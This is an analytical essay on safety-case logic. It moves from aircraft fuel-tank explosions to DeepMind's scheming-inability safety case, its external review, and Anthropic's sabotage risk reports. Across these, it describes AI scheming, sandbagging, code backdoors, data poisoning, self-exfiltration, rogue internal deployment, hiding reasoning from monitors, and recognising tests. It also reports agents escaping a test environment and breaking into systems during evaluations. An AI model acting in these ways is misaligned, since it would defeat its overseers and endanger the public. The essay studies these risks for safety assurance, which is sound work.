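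Before approving the 747, engineers tested the gauge's probes and showed that they could withstand several thousand volts without sparking. Those tests did not cover decades of use. Some probes on other aircraft passed a test at 2,000 volts when new, but after more than 30 years of exposure to contaminants in the fuel, sparks jumped across them at as little as 50 volts. A list of components that cannot cause a spark may therefore become wrong as an aircraft ages.

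The NTSB called it "fundamentally flawed" to rely solely on eliminating ignition sources while accepting flammable vapor in fuel tanks, because experience had shown that nobody could predict and reliably eliminate every source. The board also warned against treating fault trees and similar analyses as the only proof that a fuel system is safe. *TWA 800 Overview*, an NTSB presentation, lists the need for an independent means of overcoming catastrophic failures "regardless of the calculated probability of failure". AECL's 100,000-fold improvement illustrates why a low calculated probability does not remove that need.

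The board had recommended measures against flammable vapour as early as 1996, but in May 2001 the FAA still focused mainly on preventing ignition in existing aircraft. It ordered manufacturers to review their designs and show that no ignition source could exist in the tanks. Only new designs also had to minimise flammable vapour or survive its ignition. Two months earlier, the empty centre tank of a Thai Airways 737 had exploded at a gate in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant. Investigators did not find the ignition source in that accident either.

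The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) lists several ignition sources found after manufacturers had completed the reviews, which had missed them. On the Airbus A320, lightning could cause sparks at the fuel probes, and a badly fitted screw could fall into a pump's electrical windings. A Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapour. In 2006, a wing tank on a 727 exploded in Bangalore after engineers had added protective sleeves to the pump wiring. Early information suggested that this change had made the sleeves wear out prematurely, so a measure against one ignition source may have created another.

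The FAA concluded that it was unlikely to identify and eliminate every ignition source. Its 2008 rule limited how often the most hazardous tanks on new airliners and many existing ones could contain flammable vapour. Manufacturers could instead use a system that prevented an explosion after ignition. The usual way to make the vapour non-flammable is inerting, which replaces air in the tank with nitrogen until too little oxygen remains for combustion. The rule generally allows a tank with an inerting system to be flammable for no more than 3% of the time on average across the fleet, with a separate 3% limit for take-off and climb on warm days.

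Cost was one reason regulators had not done this sooner. In the 1990s, an industry advisory group judged military inerting systems too heavy, complicated, unreliable and expensive for airliners. Those systems kept oxygen at 9% or less to protect tanks from combat damage. FAA tests later showed that 12% was low enough to protect against the ignition hazards likely on a commercial aircraft, which made a lighter and cheaper system possible.

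Airlines and manufacturers disputed how much further the new rule would reduce the risk. The FAA estimated that the earlier measures against ignition would prevent 50% of future explosions, with a plausible range of 25% to 75%. The Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, proposed 90% but supplied no data. The FAA also estimated that reducing flammability would prevent 95% of the remaining explosions. Airbus estimated that flammability would fall by a factor of three to five, not twenty. The table compares the estimates, taking four as the middle of Airbus's range and 100% as the risk before any of these measures.

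| Explosions prevented by measures against ignition | Risk left by those measures alone | Risk left if less vapour prevents 95% of the rest | Risk left if less vapour cuts the rest fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 3.8% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 25% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Even with Airbus's more modest figure, reducing the vapour lowers the risk in every row, without anyone needing to know which ignition sources the reviews missed. In 1989, a terrorist's bomb, which a review of pumps and wiring would not have covered, punctured the centre tank of an Avianca 727 over Colombia and ignited the vapour. The NTSB found that the bomb itself had not compromised the aircraft's structure, and the FAA believes a system that reduced or mitigated tank fires would have prevented the tank explosion.

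The table's first column mattered to the critics because the rule would save fewer lives for the same money if measures against ignition already prevented 90% of explosions. Airbus and the airlines argued that the benefits would then no longer justify the costs. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on a confident estimate of how complete the list of ignition sources is.

Every fuel tank explosion needs flammable vapour. If an inerting system could remove the vapour completely, its absence would rule out an explosion by modus tollens. The FAA's measures made flammable vapour less likely but did not eliminate it, so some risk remains when the system is out of service or the tank is not fully inert. Protective systems can also create new hazards. In 1989, foam installed to limit explosions in an auxiliary tank on a Beech 400 built up static electricity during refuelling and ignited vapour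 in a part of the fuel system that had no foam.

The FAA therefore kept working on ignition too. Its *Fuel Tank Vent Fire Protection* (2016) requires designs that give passengers more time to escape by delaying for two and a half minutes any explosion caused by an outside fire spreading through the vents. The agency's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank and System Lightning Protection* relaxed the rules on lightning by replacing a requirement for triple-redundant protection with a performance standard.

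### What accident reports can prove

A single accident can refute a claim that a hazard is impossible. The Tyler overdoses disproved the claim that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the explosions disproved the claim that engineers had eliminated every ignition source. But neither series of accidents shows how often people are wrong to infer safety from the removal of one cause.

Suppose 100 manufacturers each fix the cause of an accident. In 90 cases no other serious cause remains, but the other ten machines have a second accident. Every report on a second accident will describe a fix that was not enough, so someone who reads only those reports will greatly overestimate how often the inference fails. The same selection effect applies to other famous failures, such as those at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike.

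However, the 90 successes are hard to count, because a machine may have no further accidents even though another pathway is open. The Therac-25 in Tyler treated 500 patients over two years without a serious accident, although its software had the fatal fault the whole time. If the centre had retired it in February 1986, its record would have suggested that it was safe. A count of machines that had no second accident would therefore include some that avoided one only by luck.

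Through 2005, airliners with heated centre tanks had suffered three fuel tank explosions in about 430 million flight hours, or roughly one per 140 million. Several airlines and trade associations wanted the FAA to use that rate when it estimated how often tanks explode. The FAA instead chose one per 100 million, as Boeing had proposed, because it believed that the measures against ignition since Flight 800 had already prevented accidents, which would not appear in the record.

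The record could not show how well those measures worked. The FAA calculated that they had been in effect for about 170 million flight hours. If the measures had done nothing and explosions occurred at a rate of one per 100 million hours, there would still be an 18% chance of no explosion in that time.

Inspections of machines that have not had an accident avoid part of this bias. After Flight 800, industry groups inspected the fuel tanks of more than 800 aircraft, a sample intended to represent the fleet. Such a survey can estimate how common a fault is before it causes an accident, but inspectors find only what they know to look for and can reach. Ordinary visual inspections would probably have missed worn wiring inside a conduit or debris inside a pump. The ignition sources found after the manufacturers' reviews are more direct evidence of incomplete lists, and most of them were found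 without an explosion. But the FAA selected those examples to justify a new rule, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of such reviews miss something important.

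## The external review of Google DeepMind's inability case

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company because it lacked abilities that any such harm would need. Such abilities would be like the flammable vapour that every fuel tank explosion needs. Outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

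### One requirement for every route

The safety case is about what would happen if the model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend. It names two abilities. Stealth is skill at acting without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developer uses it and who checks its work, together with the ability to use that knowledge. In the reviewers' account, the argument is:

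1. If a misaligned model causes severe harm, it has both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, line 1 is "if H then (S and A)" and line 2 is "not S or not A". The argument is therefore a valid modus tollens, unlike the argument about the filtered biology model. Phuong and colleagues supported line 2 with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. But poor results on those tests establish the conclusion only if line 1 is true.

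Shah and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, explain that an argument like this can save a developer from needing a different set of tests for each way a misaligned model might do harm. If every kind of harm requires the same few abilities, the developer can test for those instead. But a model will probably pass these general tests before it is capable of any particular harm, and once it passes them, the argument no longer holds. They therefore say that developers cannot ultimately rely on the argument alone and will have to add tests for specific risks.

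The reviewers give another reason to expect the safety case to become obsolete soon. Developers want their models to understand the setting they work in, to plan, and to work out what other people believe, because these skills make a model more useful. The same skills contribute to awareness and stealth, so a developer who relies on the safety case also weakens it by improving its models. Phuong and colleagues limited the case to immediate successors of the model within four months, but the reviewers wanted them to specify what behaviour would invalidate it sooner.

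Line 1 contains two claims, that severe harm needs stealth and that it needs awareness. If a model lacks both abilities, either claim alone is enough to reach the conclusion, so refuting only the claim about stealth does not defeat the argument.

### What the reviewers did

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield co-wrote the review. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

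The reviewers read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing each other. Two of them then each checked the logic of one branch and criticised the other's work. The team also drew up its own list of routes to severe harm, searched for counterexamples, read the sources DeepMind had cited, and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

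The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to correct for a developer's natural bias towards its own argument. People who look for objections will nearly always find some, so the number of objections matters little compared with whether any of them defeats a premise that the conclusion needs.

The reviewers' most important finding was that DeepMind had not established line 1. They did not find that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they say their counter-cases do not try to show that severe harm will occur. Like the respondent in Godden and Walton's account, they showed that a conclusion was unproven without showing that it was false.

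DeepMind's case for the stealth requirement began with the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. In its argument diagram, DeepMind listed the evidence for this claim as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers looked for the examples and found none. The closest support was a statement, in a short paragraph, that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. To apply this to AI, DeepMind also had to assume that people will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees, and that AI agents are similar enough to employees for the same oversight to work.

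To support the awareness requirement, DeepMind claimed expert consensus and cited two works. The first, by Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its training and deployment. The reviewers agree that this supports the view that deliberate scheming (covertly pursuing a misaligned aim) requires some awareness, but it doesn't establish how much. The second, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its training rewards it, even though DeepMind cited it for the claim that awareness is necessary.

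### Two software failures as counterexamples

The reviewers offer two counterexamples to the stealth requirement from ordinary software engineering. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change went through a trusted channel and the usual controls failed to stop it, without anyone at the company needing exceptional skill at concealment.

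DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's outage meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's losses were less than half of $1 billion, so the reviewers have only one counterexample by their own standard.

The CrowdStrike outage may not count as severe harm by DeepMind's standard. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and deliberately leave the exact threshold to society. Someone could reasonably say that an expensive outage, from which most of the affected businesses recovered, falls short. The reviewers reply that a developer who claims to have ruled out severe harm has to say what it is. They are right that the claim cannot be tested otherwise, but the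 outage is a counterexample to the premise only if severe harm is read broadly enough to include it.

A second objection is that these were accidents, while DeepMind was discussing a model that might cause harm deliberately. DeepMind's premise was about humans, so human cases are relevant. But its supporting paragraph was about sabotage and takeover, which are deliberate, and the engineers at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital were trying to do their jobs.

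The accidents are still evidence about deliberate harm. Reviewers see the code but not the motive behind it, so a saboteur could have submitted the same faulty update and faced the same checks. DeepMind could answer that the saboteur would first have to find a change that is destructive but looks innocent, and that this is what stealth means. That seems a good answer to the suggestion that no stealth is needed, but it is a weaker defence of requiring *top human-level* stealth, because changes that nobody had tried to disguise also passed the checks.

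Such accidents are also rare, which matters if the premise is only that severe harm is unlikely without stealth. Suppose that one software change in 100 million passes every check and then causes severe harm, independently of the others. A company that makes a million changes a year has a risk of about 1% a year. If AI agents increase the number to 50 million and the checks stay equally good, the risk rises to about 39%, even if the agents are no stealthier than the engineers they replaced. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good record with human employees may not carry over to AI agents that do far more work.

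The reviewers briefly mention a third case, the French bank Société Générale. It is in some ways the closest parallel, because the trader responsible for the bank's huge losses in 2008 acted deliberately and hid what he was doing. But because he hid his actions, the case is a poor counterexample to the claim that harm requires stealth, unless one can show that his skill was below the level DeepMind had in mind.

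None of these cases affects the other half of line 1, the situational awareness requirement. The engineers and the trader knew where they worked and what their systems did, so their failures are not evidence that a model could cause severe harm without situational awareness. Even if the CrowdStrike case completely refuted the stealth requirement, DeepMind could still argue that severe harm requires situational awareness and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it.

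### Mistakes by the people using the model

The reviewers challenged both requirements with three invented scenarios, in which an employee's error creates the opportunity for harm.

| Employee's error | Possible result | Abilities the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher gives a test environment too many permissions and open internet access | The agent gains a foothold outside the company's oversight | Cybersecurity and long-term planning |
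| An engineer lets a coding agent work on important systems, and a colleague approves its change without seeing the danger | A cloud service fails, disrupting customers such as airlines and hospitals | Writing and modifying code |
| A security engineer, working under time pressure, gives a tool that looks for software flaws broad access and rushes its patch into use | The patch contains a new weakness, which outsiders exploit | Cybersecurity, and writing and modifying code |

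The reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful in all three scenarios but necessary in none. They consider all three scenarios moderately plausible unless the company adds further protections. If they are right, the scenarios could happen even if all of DeepMind's tests were accurate.

The coding scenario is the most convincing because it requires only that a model write a flawed change and that a person miss the flaw, and software engineers see both regularly. The test-environment scenario is more debatable. An agent that surveys its own permissions and then moves beyond the company's reach seems to be using situational awareness, which DeepMind defines to include seeking information about its deployment. The reviewers could reply that the employee's error makes this information so easy to obtain that the agent needs little awareness. Their labels are judgements about imagined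 events, and they did not run a model to test those judgements. AI agents did get out of a test environment in July 2026, but they were much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A well-meaning model could also make the error in the coding scenario. Shah and colleagues would then classify the harm as a mistake, meaning that the AI system did not know its output would cause harm the developer did not intend. They treat mistakes separately from misalignment and exclude them from their main plan, arguing that ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely" and should work for AI too. The main exceptions they see are military uses and research that produces a dangerous technology.

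The two software failures bear more directly on that judgement than on the stealth requirement, because they were mistakes, at companies with strong financial reasons to prevent them. A few such events over decades are compatible with "extremely unlikely", especially if the bar for severe harm is very high. But a developer who relies on that judgement needs a separate safety case for mistakes, since a test of stealth provides no evidence about them.

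### What the deployment can supply

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model got the knowledge it lacked from a text supplied to it, and a model can similarly get situational awareness from its deployment. A model that cannot work out where it is running may learn this from its instructions, from notes saved during earlier sessions, or from a document an employee gives it. It may also be given access that it would otherwise have needed situational awareness to obtain.

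Let Aₘ mean that the model works out its situation for itself, and A_d that the deployment supplies the information. If severe harm does require awareness, the requirement is

A = Aₘ or A_d

A test that gives the model no help can show that Aₘ is false. To conclude that A is false, the developer also has to rule out A_d, which is a fact about the prompts, memory, tools and permissions around the model.

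The deployment can also contribute to stealth. A system may divide a large task into many small actions that each look harmless, or produce more work than people can check. Harm may then go unnoticed even if the model isn't especially good at hiding it.

The reviewers described a deployed system with eleven components, including the people who assign and review work, the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory, its tools, its permissions and the monitors that watch it. By their account, DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model itself. The awareness tests, however, did run the model as an agent that could read and change files.

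Those tests were also less varied than their number suggests. In nine of the eleven, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests in total. A model might fail such a task because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, not because it is unaware of its situation. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought that two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two counted weakly against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of cases, although the reviewers thought that test measured persuasion more than stealth. They concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks the abilities tested, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

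The reviewers suggest changing the argument so that it requires the model to lack both abilities. They reason that a stealthy model without awareness could receive the missing information, while an aware model without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or act openly with people who approve of what it is doing. In symbols, the new argument is:

1. If H then (S or A).
2. Not S and not A.
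3. Therefore not H.

This argument is also valid. Line 1 is now easier to defend, because it says only that severe harm requires at least one of the two abilities. Line 2 is harder to defend, because both sets of tests must be right. But the weaker line 1 is still false if, as in the reviewers' scenarios, an employee's mistake can lead to severe harm through a model that has neither ability.

### "Harm via scheming" and "harm"

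DeepMind's diagram made the headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's text repeatedly referred to severe harm *via scheming*, and its abstract used the more cautious phrase "almost certainly incapable". Scheming is covert by definition, so harm via scheming needs some stealth. DeepMind would still have to defend the level of stealth it chose, but this narrower premise is much more plausible than the claim that all severe harm needs stealth.

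After discussing the headline claim with DeepMind, the reviewers understood its breadth to be intentional rather than careless wording. The reasoning was that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, so only a model able to hide from that oversight could cause such harm. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments for the other routes.

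Shah and colleagues at DeepMind explicitly count as misaligned a model that does harm without trying to hide it, and they note that this makes misalignment broader than deception. The headline claim covers such a model, but the argument covers it only if someone would notice the harm and stop it in time.

The stealth requirement therefore depends on the completeness claim that hiding is the only way past oversight. A harmful action could also succeed because it is too fast for anyone to respond, because the people who see it approve it or do not understand it, or because nobody is watching. In a fault tree, hiding and these alternatives are separate inputs to an OR gate, and a test of stealth addresses only hiding.

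This also makes it doubtful that the argument is an inability argument. In the example of the robber and the diamond, an infant cannot steal the diamond whether or not there is a guard. A clumsy adult cannot steal it while a competent guard is watching, but could if the guard fell asleep. DeepMind's argument resembles the second case, since a model without stealth is harmless only where the oversight works. The reviewers likewise wrote in an early note that a model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

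### Research paper or deployment decision

The reviewers list twenty defeaters and mark ten as already noted by DeepMind. Five of those ten concern oversight: a model might act too fast for people to respond, have abilities they cannot follow, or get more opportunities than a human employee, and companies might oversee AI less strictly because there is too much work to check or because strict oversight costs money. The other five concern the tests, including the possibility that a model deliberately performs badly. By the reviewers' marking, DeepMind had not raised the possibility of severe harm without situational awareness, so this was one of the review's main additions.

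DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its doubts, which made the review easier. But a published doubt still counts against the conclusion until someone resolves it. Phuong and colleagues believed that their safety case would hold in the near future despite these problems. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. Without those steps, a reader cannot tell whether DeepMind thought a doubt was negligible or just hard to deal with.

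The reviewers may also have held the paper to the wrong standard. They judged it as a safety case supporting a deployment decision, though they admit they could not tell whether it supported one. The public model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the paper, which suggests it played some role in the release. But DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and the paper may have been meant mainly to present new tests.

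If the inability case was research, several of the criticisms are much weaker. The reviewers wanted a log of hazards, numerical targets for reducing risk, an exact description of the deployed system, and evidence about the company's safety culture. They also note that engineers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can do by testing behaviour alone. A first attempt at a new kind of safety argument could hardly provide all this, and the reviewers themselves say that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

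The criticism of line 1 does not depend on the standard, because a research paper that concludes that a model is almost certainly incapable of severe harm also needs true premises. If the paper was meant only to illustrate the form of such an argument, it could have stated a conditional conclusion that none of the review's counterexamples would refute: *if* severe harm requires both abilities, these test results are evidence that the model cannot cause it.

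### The inability argument inside a larger safety case

In August 2026, some of the same people tried to use DeepMind's argument as one part of a larger safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. The company's chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software.

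DeepMind's safety case was a poor fit for RobotCorp because it concerned use inside Google, and a customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it. RobotCorp also could not accept the $1 billion threshold that the April reviewers had assumed. RobotCorp considered any loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty unacceptable.

The team therefore began with the routes to harm. Their main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They divide this allowance among three sources:

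- human malice, with a limit of 1 in 20,000;
- mistakes, with a limit of 1 in 40,000;
- scheming by the agent, with a limit of 1 in 40,000.

The three limits add up to exactly 1 in 10,000. The team then divides scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the agent's actions on RobotCorp's own systems.

There are three lines of defence against harm through the robots' software: DeepMind's argument that the model is unable to scheme, physical limits on the robots that no software can override, and checks on the agent's code before it enters the product. A scheming agent could hurt someone this way only if all three failed, so they form an AND gate. Like the hardware circuit added to the Therac-25, the physical limits also protect against honest mistakes in the code, which a test of the model's stealth cannot do.

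Barrett and colleagues examined whether it was a harmless simplification to assume that every scheming route needs both stealth and awareness. They decided it was not and recorded the assumption as a defeater. They were also surprised that DeepMind had started from two abilities, since safety engineers usually start from a list of hazards. In their view, the combined safety case makes up for this weakness with its breakdown by route and added controls.

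If so, the inability argument contributes very little. Many of the doubts that would defeat it on its own matter less in the combined safety case, because the other two defences do not depend on it. The team acknowledges that it is somewhat incoherent to keep an argument they describe elsewhere as flawed, and they expect to remove it from any later version. They also doubt that inability arguments will keep working for the most capable systems. A genuine inability argument, which assumed nothing about oversight, would still be very useful to companies like RobotCorp, because it would hold wherever they used the model.

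The combined safety case is far from complete. The team has not derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 and has yet to gather most of the evidence for the controls. It leaves malice and mistakes to separate safety cases, which were outside the project. Because of such gaps, the team changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls.

The breakdown may also omit a route to harm. It divides harm without human malice into scheming and mistakes, and defines scheming as intentional and covert. An agent that knowingly did harm in the open would fit neither category, unless "mistake" covers everything that is not scheming. This is the same kind of misaligned model that DeepMind's argument did not handle well. The team states that every harm scenario belongs to exactly one branch, but they had not yet tested this rule on scenarios with mixed causes.

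The review team found other omissions when it compared its work with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations. An AI agent might have a bad influence on employees, teach a malicious one new skills, or open RobotCorp's systems to an outsider. Neither DeepMind's argument nor the team's own analysis of routes to harm had covered these possibilities.

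## Safety cases that list pathways and argue that the list is complete

DeepMind tried to do without a list of pathways by naming two abilities that every route to severe harm would require. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead lists pathways to catastrophe and argues that each adds little risk. It then has to argue that the pathways missing from the list also add little.

### Nine pathways to sabotage

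In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. It defined sabotage as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. In its announcement, Anthropic said it called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because the document described the existing level of risk without arguing that the risk met a level set in advance.

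METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to unpublished evidence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine pathways and a grade for each. The last column of the table refers to Anthropic's later list, from August 2026.

| Pathway | What the model would do | METR's grade for the information provided | Still listed in August 2026? |
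|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Hold back effort across safety research | Sufficient | Yes |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Spoil particular experiments or safeguards | Non-critical issue | Yes |
| Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses for future misaligned models to use | Sufficient | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Corrupt the training data of future models | Non-critical issue | Yes |
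| Leaks | Release information to damage the developer | Sufficient | No |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself out of the company and operate independently | Sufficient | Yes |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running without permission inside the company | Sufficient | Yes |
| Sabotage at other developers | Undermine research at other well-resourced AI companies | Sufficient | Yes |
| Sabotage in governments | Undermine decisions within major governments | Sufficient | Yes |

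METR also graded the analysis of each pathway and found it sufficient in all nine cases. A "non-critical" grade meant a significant issue that did not threaten the report's conclusion. In the two cases in the table, Anthropic had not explained how it judged how complex a saboteur's actions would have to be. METR thought this could matter because existing models might conceivably manage such sabotage at a company that took no precautions.

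METR agreed that the risk from each of the nine pathways was low, and fully agreed that this indicated low sabotage risk overall. The second conclusion depends on the list of pathways being complete. None of the twelve issues METR raised was a missing pathway, but the closest showed that a list can include a pathway and still omit one way a model could follow it. For the first two pathways, Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might do safety work badly, and METR pointed out that a model could also slow a team down by steering it towards the wrong work.

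Even if the list is complete, nine low risks can add up to a total that is not low, and the total can't be calculated from ratings such as "low" and "very low". If each pathway has a probability of at most r, the probability that at least one operates is at most 9r, whether or not the pathways are independent. If all the unlisted pathways together have a probability of at most u, the total is at most 9r + u. To keep that total below 1 in 1,000 when u is 1 in 10,000, the nine pathways must average less than 1 in 10,000.

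### General claims that also cover unlisted pathways

Anthropic supplemented its list with three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

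Anthropic found these claims reassuring about most of the "most salient" pathways but not sufficient by themselves, so it also analysed the pathways individually.

Unlike the analyses of individual pathways, the general claims describe the model, so they also apply to pathways nobody listed. If an unlisted pathway requires hours of complicated, well-hidden work, a model that cannot do such work cannot follow it. Anthropic thus combined the two repairs, using conditions that many pathways share to make up for a list that might be incomplete. This does not protect against simple pathways, which a model could follow without that ability. And if one of the general claims is false, the risk goes up on many pathways at once.

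METR accepted the claim about complex tasks and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception in the reasoning it writes before answering, which developers can read. METR replied that training might teach a model to leave its misaligned goals out of this text without planning the omission. A model might also learn to recognise a test without writing about it, which would weaken the alignment tests behind the claim about goals. METR still considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

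METR had asked Anthropic how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible, but after investigating further it found that this might not have been true and revised parts of the report. METR could not have discovered this by checking the logic of the draft.

By August 2026, Anthropic's models had become far more capable, and their unreliability at complex tasks was no longer one of the main claims in the company's argument about misalignment.

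### The decomposition of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models as of 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models into three terms. Let L be harm that arises naturally, meaning that nobody made the model misaligned on purpose, and comes about by one of eight listed pathways. Let U be harm that arises naturally but by an unlisted pathway, and E be harm from misalignment that a person or another AI system engineered deliberately. The total is

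R = L + U + E

Anthropic then divides L by the kind of misalignment. Some is already known, because Anthropic has seen examples of it. The rest is unknown and severe, and is either pervasive, showing up across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, showing up only in particular ones. For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

chance that it is present × harm if it is present × chance that nobody stops the harm

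| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it is present | Harm if it is present | Chance that nobody stops the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by the harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Each row needs only one very small factor. For pervasive misalignment, the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3, since Anthropic is only moderately confident that it could stop the harm. Much of the table also depends on Claim 1, which is outside it and says that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic often reasons that it would have seen signs of any severe misalignment. This reasoning holds only if the models cannot hide those signs.

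Claims 7 and 8 cover the remaining terms. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, in other words that U is low, and Claim 8 is that E is low.

The three terms cover every case by definition. Misalignment is either engineered or not, and if it is not, the harm comes either through a listed pathway or through some other. U is therefore the "any other way" branch of the fault tree. Anthropic only has to show that the other pathways add little risk, which is a more modest and more defensible claim than that the eight listed pathways are the only ones.

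Some of the evidence about L also applies to U. A model without severe misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by any pathway, so Claim 3, if true, lowers both terms. The evidence about safeguards applies less well to U, because a company puts its safeguards where it expects trouble. Known misalignment is even harder to account for. It is already present, so the first factor gives no protection, and the estimate of harm depends on someone having thought of the ways it could do damage.

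### What supports Claim 7

Anthropic's direct support for Claim 7 is essentially that its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight pathways. It adds that for each pathway there is a good case that the harm is unlikely or that the company would notice and stop it. But that is evidence about L, and however strong it is, Anthropic learns nothing from it about a ninth pathway.

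The remaining evidence that the list is complete is a search that found no other pathways. As in the no-alternatives argument, the strength of this evidence depends on how thorough the search was, since a team could truthfully say "We could not think of any others" after either an afternoon or a year of work.

Anthropic gives about nine pages to Claim 1 and about two to Claim 7, though a short argument can be a good one. The four headings in the limitations section cover ways Anthropic might be wrong about the model: stronger covert capabilities than expected, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests, and context-dependent misalignment that is hard to find. None of the headings covers the possibility that the list of pathways is incomplete.

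The list also deserves some credit because the people who wrote it know how Anthropic works from the inside and have revised it over several reports. When Anthropic released the pilot, it said that drafting it and working with reviewers had led it to revise its threat models substantially. This shows that the search was serious, but also that well-informed people had earlier produced threat models that needed substantial changes.

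Anthropic supports Claim 8 differently, arguing that it would be hard to build a capable backdoor into a model without anyone noticing, and that few people would have a motive, since a catastrophe would not serve their interests. The argument about difficulty has to allow for displacement, because someone who engineers misalignment can also choose the pathway and has good reason to choose one that the company has not listed. The argument about motive is weaker, because a saboteur may intend something much less harmful and cause a catastrophe by mistake.

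### A shorter list and a higher rating

Leaks that sabotage the developer were on the list of pathways in October 2025 but not in August 2026. A plausible reason is that leaks would hurt Anthropic but not obviously lead to a catastrophe, and METR had agreed that they added little risk in the case of Opus 4. An author can also drop a pathway because it overlaps with others. For instance, a leak of the model's own weights would resemble self-exfiltration.

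A pathway can still exist after it is dropped from the list. In the 2026 decomposition, any risk from leaks moves from L to U, so Claim 7 has to cover it. METR's agreement about Opus 4 is poor evidence for this, since Mythos 5 and Model 2 are much more capable and do more of the company's work. The later report should name each pathway it drops and explain why it no longer matters, so that readers can find the change when they compare the two reports. Otherwise, the claim that the list is complete can be true of each report separately even though the lists differ.

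The risk rating went up while the list became shorter. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In a later document on its models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the new rating reflects lower confidence more than a new estimate of the harm.

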